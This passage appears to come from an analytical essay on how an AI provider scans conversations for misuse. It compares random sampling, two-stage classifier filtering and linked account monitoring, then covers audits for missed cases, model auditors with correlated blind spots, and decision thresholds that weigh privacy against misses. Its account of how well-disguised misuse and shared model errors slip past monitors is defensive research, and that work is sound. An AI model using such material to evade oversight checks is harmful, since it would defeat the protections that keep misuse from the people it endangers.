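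- The provider deletes a sampled conversation once someone has read it, and a flagged one after 30 days.
- All the customers are businesses that can store their own logs. (Without this, customer-held storage couldn't cover the traffic.)

| Approach | Violating conversations caught | Offenders caught, of 51 | Innocent conversations scored | Innocent conversations stored | Innocent conversations people read in a day | Who reads them |
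|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 million | 1 million | Provider's reviewers |
| Two-stage filtering | 81 | 41 or 42 | 100 million | 30,000 | 1,000 | Provider's reviewers |
| Linked monitoring, 30 days | About 90 | 41 or 42 | 100 million | 3 billion | 2,000 | Provider's reviewers |
| The same, with customer-held storage | 40 to 90 | 40 to 42 | 100 million | 3 billion, held by customers | 2,000 | Customers' own staff |
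| No scanning | Only what outsiders report | Only what outsiders report | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

The random sample needs more than 2,000 full-time readers to catch one violating conversation, and those readers have a 39% chance of noticing even the busy account. Two-stage filtering needs two or three readers for about 1,080 conversations.

Linked monitoring adds little for this traffic. Once reviewers confirm one conversation from the busy account, they can open the other 49 in the store, whereas filtering alone would have shown them about 40 of the 50. The extra conversations help them work out what the offender did and whom to warn, but linking doesn't catch anyone new, because the other 50 accounts have only one violating conversation each. The provider has to store 100,000 times as many conversations to get this extra detail. Anthropic bases its argument for retention on different traffic,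 in which one piece of misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts.

With customer-held storage, about 90 violating conversations are discovered if the busy account belongs to a thief with a stolen key, but only about 40 if the customer is itself a fraud and dismisses the alert. The second case misses only one of the 51 offenders, but that offender is responsible for half of the misuse. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI could still restrict the account.

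Without scanning, the busy account carries on unless the model refuses its requests or an outsider complains.

The assumed checks are optimistic. They end up flagging about 0.001% of conversations, while the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of real queries and two earlier versions flagged 0.036% and 0.038%, even though those systems look only for weapons content. If 0.05% of conversations went to human review, people would have to read 50,000 a day, which would take about 100 reviewers.

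### Auditing what the checks let through

The two checks miss 19 violating conversations a day, but the provider doesn't know that. To find out, it can have people read a random sample of the conversations that never reached a reviewer. Lawyers do something similar when software chooses which documents they read for a lawsuit. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion" (*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, 2021). In this example, elusion is 19 in 100 million.

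If the auditors find nothing, the rule of three gives the largest plausible number of misses. The table shows that number and the lowest sensitivity consistent with it, given 81 confirmed catches a day.

| Clean readings | Misses a day could be as high as | The checks catch at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 0.08% of misuse |
| 300,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 3 million | 100 | 45% |
| 15 million | 20 | 80% |

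Reading 3,000 conversations takes one person about six working days. If none of them contains missed misuse, misses are probably below 0.1% of traffic, but that could still mean up to 100,000 a day among 100 million conversations. Lowering that limit to 100 a day would require reading three million conversations without finding a miss, which would take one person about 25 years. Even then, the provider could say only that it catches at least 45% of misuse.

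A larger audit is more likely to find a miss. With 19 misses a day, three million readings have a 57% chance of containing none, and 15 million have a 6% chance. So a provider whose checks catch 81% of misuse could rarely certify 80% through an audit that finds no misses. If the auditors find one miss in three million readings, the upper limit on daily misses rises from 100 to about 158.

The ceiling is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators want companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are.

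A provider could also mislead itself or others by repeating the audit. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations is a violation, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no violations. But a provider that draws a new sample every week and announces the first clean one has a 93% chance of finding one within a year. To prevent this, the provider needs to set the number of audits in advance and publish all the results.

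*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) covers a way to show that a herd is free of disease with fewer tests, by concentrating on the animals at greatest risk. To apply this to AI traffic, suppose the million unflagged conversations with the highest scores are each 100 times as likely as the rest to be violating. They then contain half of all the misses, and 60,000 clean readings from that group are enough to cap misses at 100 a day. A random sample of all unflagged conversations would need 50 times as many readings. But the factor of 100 is a guess about misuse that nobody has seen. If a new kind of scam is no more common among high scores than low ones, the same 60,000 readings only cap its misses at 5,000 a day.

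Clustering increases the sample needed, because conversations from the same account tend to be alike. Stevenson gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of conversations taken from each account and ρ is the correlation within accounts. With ten conversations per account and a correlation of 0.2, a sample of three million conversations grows to 8.4 million. Auditors who only want an upper bound on missed misuse should therefore sample one conversation per account.

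Audits by people can show that the checks aren't missing anything common. If spam made up one in 500 unflagged conversations, a sample of 3,000 of them would contain about six examples. But audits can't show that rare misuse is absent. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute proof would take a perfect test of every individual, which for a provider means having someone read every conversation.

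### When a model does the auditing

A model could review three million conversations in days. If it caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent conversations, it would flag about 3,000 innocent ones.

As with estimates of prevalence, a count of those marks can't certify anything, because the false ones far outnumber the three or so real cases that 100 misses a day would add. Disease-control programmes allow for false alarms by accepting a certain number of positives. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* calculates that in a survey of 500 people for tapeworm, with a target prevalence of 1%, fewer than 15 positives would count as a pass. Setting the allowance requires knowing the test's error rate, and a programme that overestimates its test's false-alarm rate may declare an infected region clean. For the model auditor, the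 allowance would be around 3,000, and a tiny error in the assumed rate would shift it by more than the number of real cases.

So people have to read the marked conversations, but there are only 3,000 of them. That takes six days' work instead of 25 years, and nearly three million people don't have a stranger reading what they wrote. The 3,000 won't be typical conversations, though. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that their model's false positives were usually borderline material and rarely harmless. An AI provider's false positives would probably come from crime novelists and security testers again.

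People who review only the conversations the model marks can't catch a violation it passed over. If the model recognises 90% of the violations that the checks missed, the audit needs 3.3 million conversations instead of three million. At 10%, it needs 30 million. If the model misses exactly the cases that the classifiers missed, it can read all 100 million conversations and find nothing, and that result won't show whether violations are rare.

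Different AI models can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Kohli's measure, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors were independent.

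Buying the auditor from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In one of its datasets, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. None of these questions concerned misuse, so the figures don't carry over, but the problem would probably persist on harder questions.

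A provider can measure how often its auditing model catches misuse that the classifiers missed. Whenever an outsider reports such a case, the provider can add the conversation, unlabelled, to those the model reviews and check whether the model flags it. A model that flags only two out of 20 such cases shouldn't be used to certify the traffic.

### Which inputs change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows how many innocent conversations people read for each violating one they catch.

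| Change | 1% random sample | Two-stage filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 12 |
| 10,000 violating conversations a day | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| One violating conversation a day | 100 million | 1,200 |
| First check wrongly flags 1%, not 0.1% | 1 million | 120 |
| Second check repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 1 million | 135 |
| Second check repeats all of them | 1 million | 1,200 |
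| The two checks together recognise 1% of misuse, not 81% | 1 million | 1,000 |

When misuse becomes 100 times as rare, reviewers must read 100 times as much innocent traffic per case under both approaches, so filtering stays about 81,000 times as efficient. Prevalence matters more for discovery, because a small random sample can reveal only fairly common misuse.

A higher false positive rate takes more staff time and reduces privacy, but it doesn't make random reading a better way to catch misuse. The average rate can also be misleading, because some users, such as expert chemists, may be flagged much more often than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier design, reported false positive rates of 1.5% on ordinary chemistry questions and 26% on expert ones, though larger classifiers did better.

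The effect of dependence between the checks is easy to underestimate. If the second check copies the first's verdict on one false alarm in ten, reviewers get about 11,000 innocent conversations a day instead of 1,000, slightly more than if the first check's false positive rate had risen tenfold. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, models dependence this way and calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". Even if the second check always copies the first, filtering still works better than reading conversations at random. But dependence changes how auditors rank, because people reading a few thousand conversations can reveal a failure the checks share that a similar model reading millions would miss.

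The approaches differ less when each offender has more violating conversations. If all 100 violating conversations came from one account, a 1% random sample would have a 63% chance of catching it. If they came from 100 accounts, the sample would catch one offender and filtering would catch 81. Linking would again catch no additional offenders. If the 50 occasional offenders returned every day, filtering alone would catch more than 99% of them within three days, provided each conversation had an independent chance of detection.

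Linked monitoring ranks first when misuse is well disguised. In the last row of the table, each conversation looks so ordinary that the checks together identify only 1% of the misuse. Filtering then does no better than the random sample at catching offenders, with a 39% chance of detecting the busy account on a given day. Linking software can compare 50 of that account's conversations, so it may well detect the pattern. It could also catch the other 50 accounts if they belong to one group, but it still can't catch any of them if they belong to 50 unconnected people. The case for storing three billion conversations therefore depends on how much misuse is both well disguised and connected, and no provider has published a figure for that.

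### Weighing a miss against innocent readings

Nobody can say how bad it is to miss a weapons attempt, or to have a stranger read about someone's divorce. Doctors have a similar problem. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) ask how likely a disease would have to be before a patient would act, which avoids putting a value on either harm. A man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, accepts four unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains. In general, a threshold *p* implies a ratio of (1 − *p*)/*p*.

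The same reasoning applies to opening a conversation. The table shows how many innocent conversations people would read per case in each part of the traffic. Reading that part is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least that many times as bad as reading one innocent conversation. In the weapons column, the provider is looking only for the one weapons attempt among the 100 violating conversations.

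| What people could read | All 100 are spam | One is a weapons attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both checks | 12 | 1,200 |
| Flagged by the first, cleared by the second | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| Never flagged | 10 million | 1 billion |

For spam, human review may not be justified even in the top row. A provider that would open a conversation only if it had at least a 10% chance of being spam is treating a missed spammer as nine times as bad as reading an innocent conversation, so 12 innocent conversations read per spammer caught is too many. It would do better to let software slow down the account.

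Weapons attempts are 100 times rarer, so reviewing the same flagged conversations finds one-hundredth as many. Most people would probably still accept having 1,200 innocent conversations read to catch one attempt. The second row is much harder to justify, because about 200 more reviewers would have to read 99,000 more innocent conversations every day to find one more attempt about every 11 days. Someone who thinks a single attempt could kill thousands might accept that. In the bottom row, the provider would have to read ten days' worth of everybody's conversations to find one attempt, and no plausible view of the harm makes that practical.

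These ratios also assume that catching a case prevents the harm. If a reviewer opens the conversation a day late and can prevent the harm only one time in ten, a missed case has to be ten times as bad to justify the same amount of review.

A man considering a biopsy can set his own threshold because he is the one who will suffer from either the needle or the cancer. The comparison with medicine is limited because a provider sets the threshold for other people. Its users lose some privacy and get nothing obvious in return, and the possible victims it is trying to protect don't know they are at risk. Even for biopsies, Vickers and colleagues compare tests over a range of thresholds, from 10% to 40%, because men would choose different ones. A provider could likewise publish the range it uses for each kind of misuse, so users could see how many innocent people's conversations it is prepared to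 read to catch one spammer or one person trying to build a weapon.
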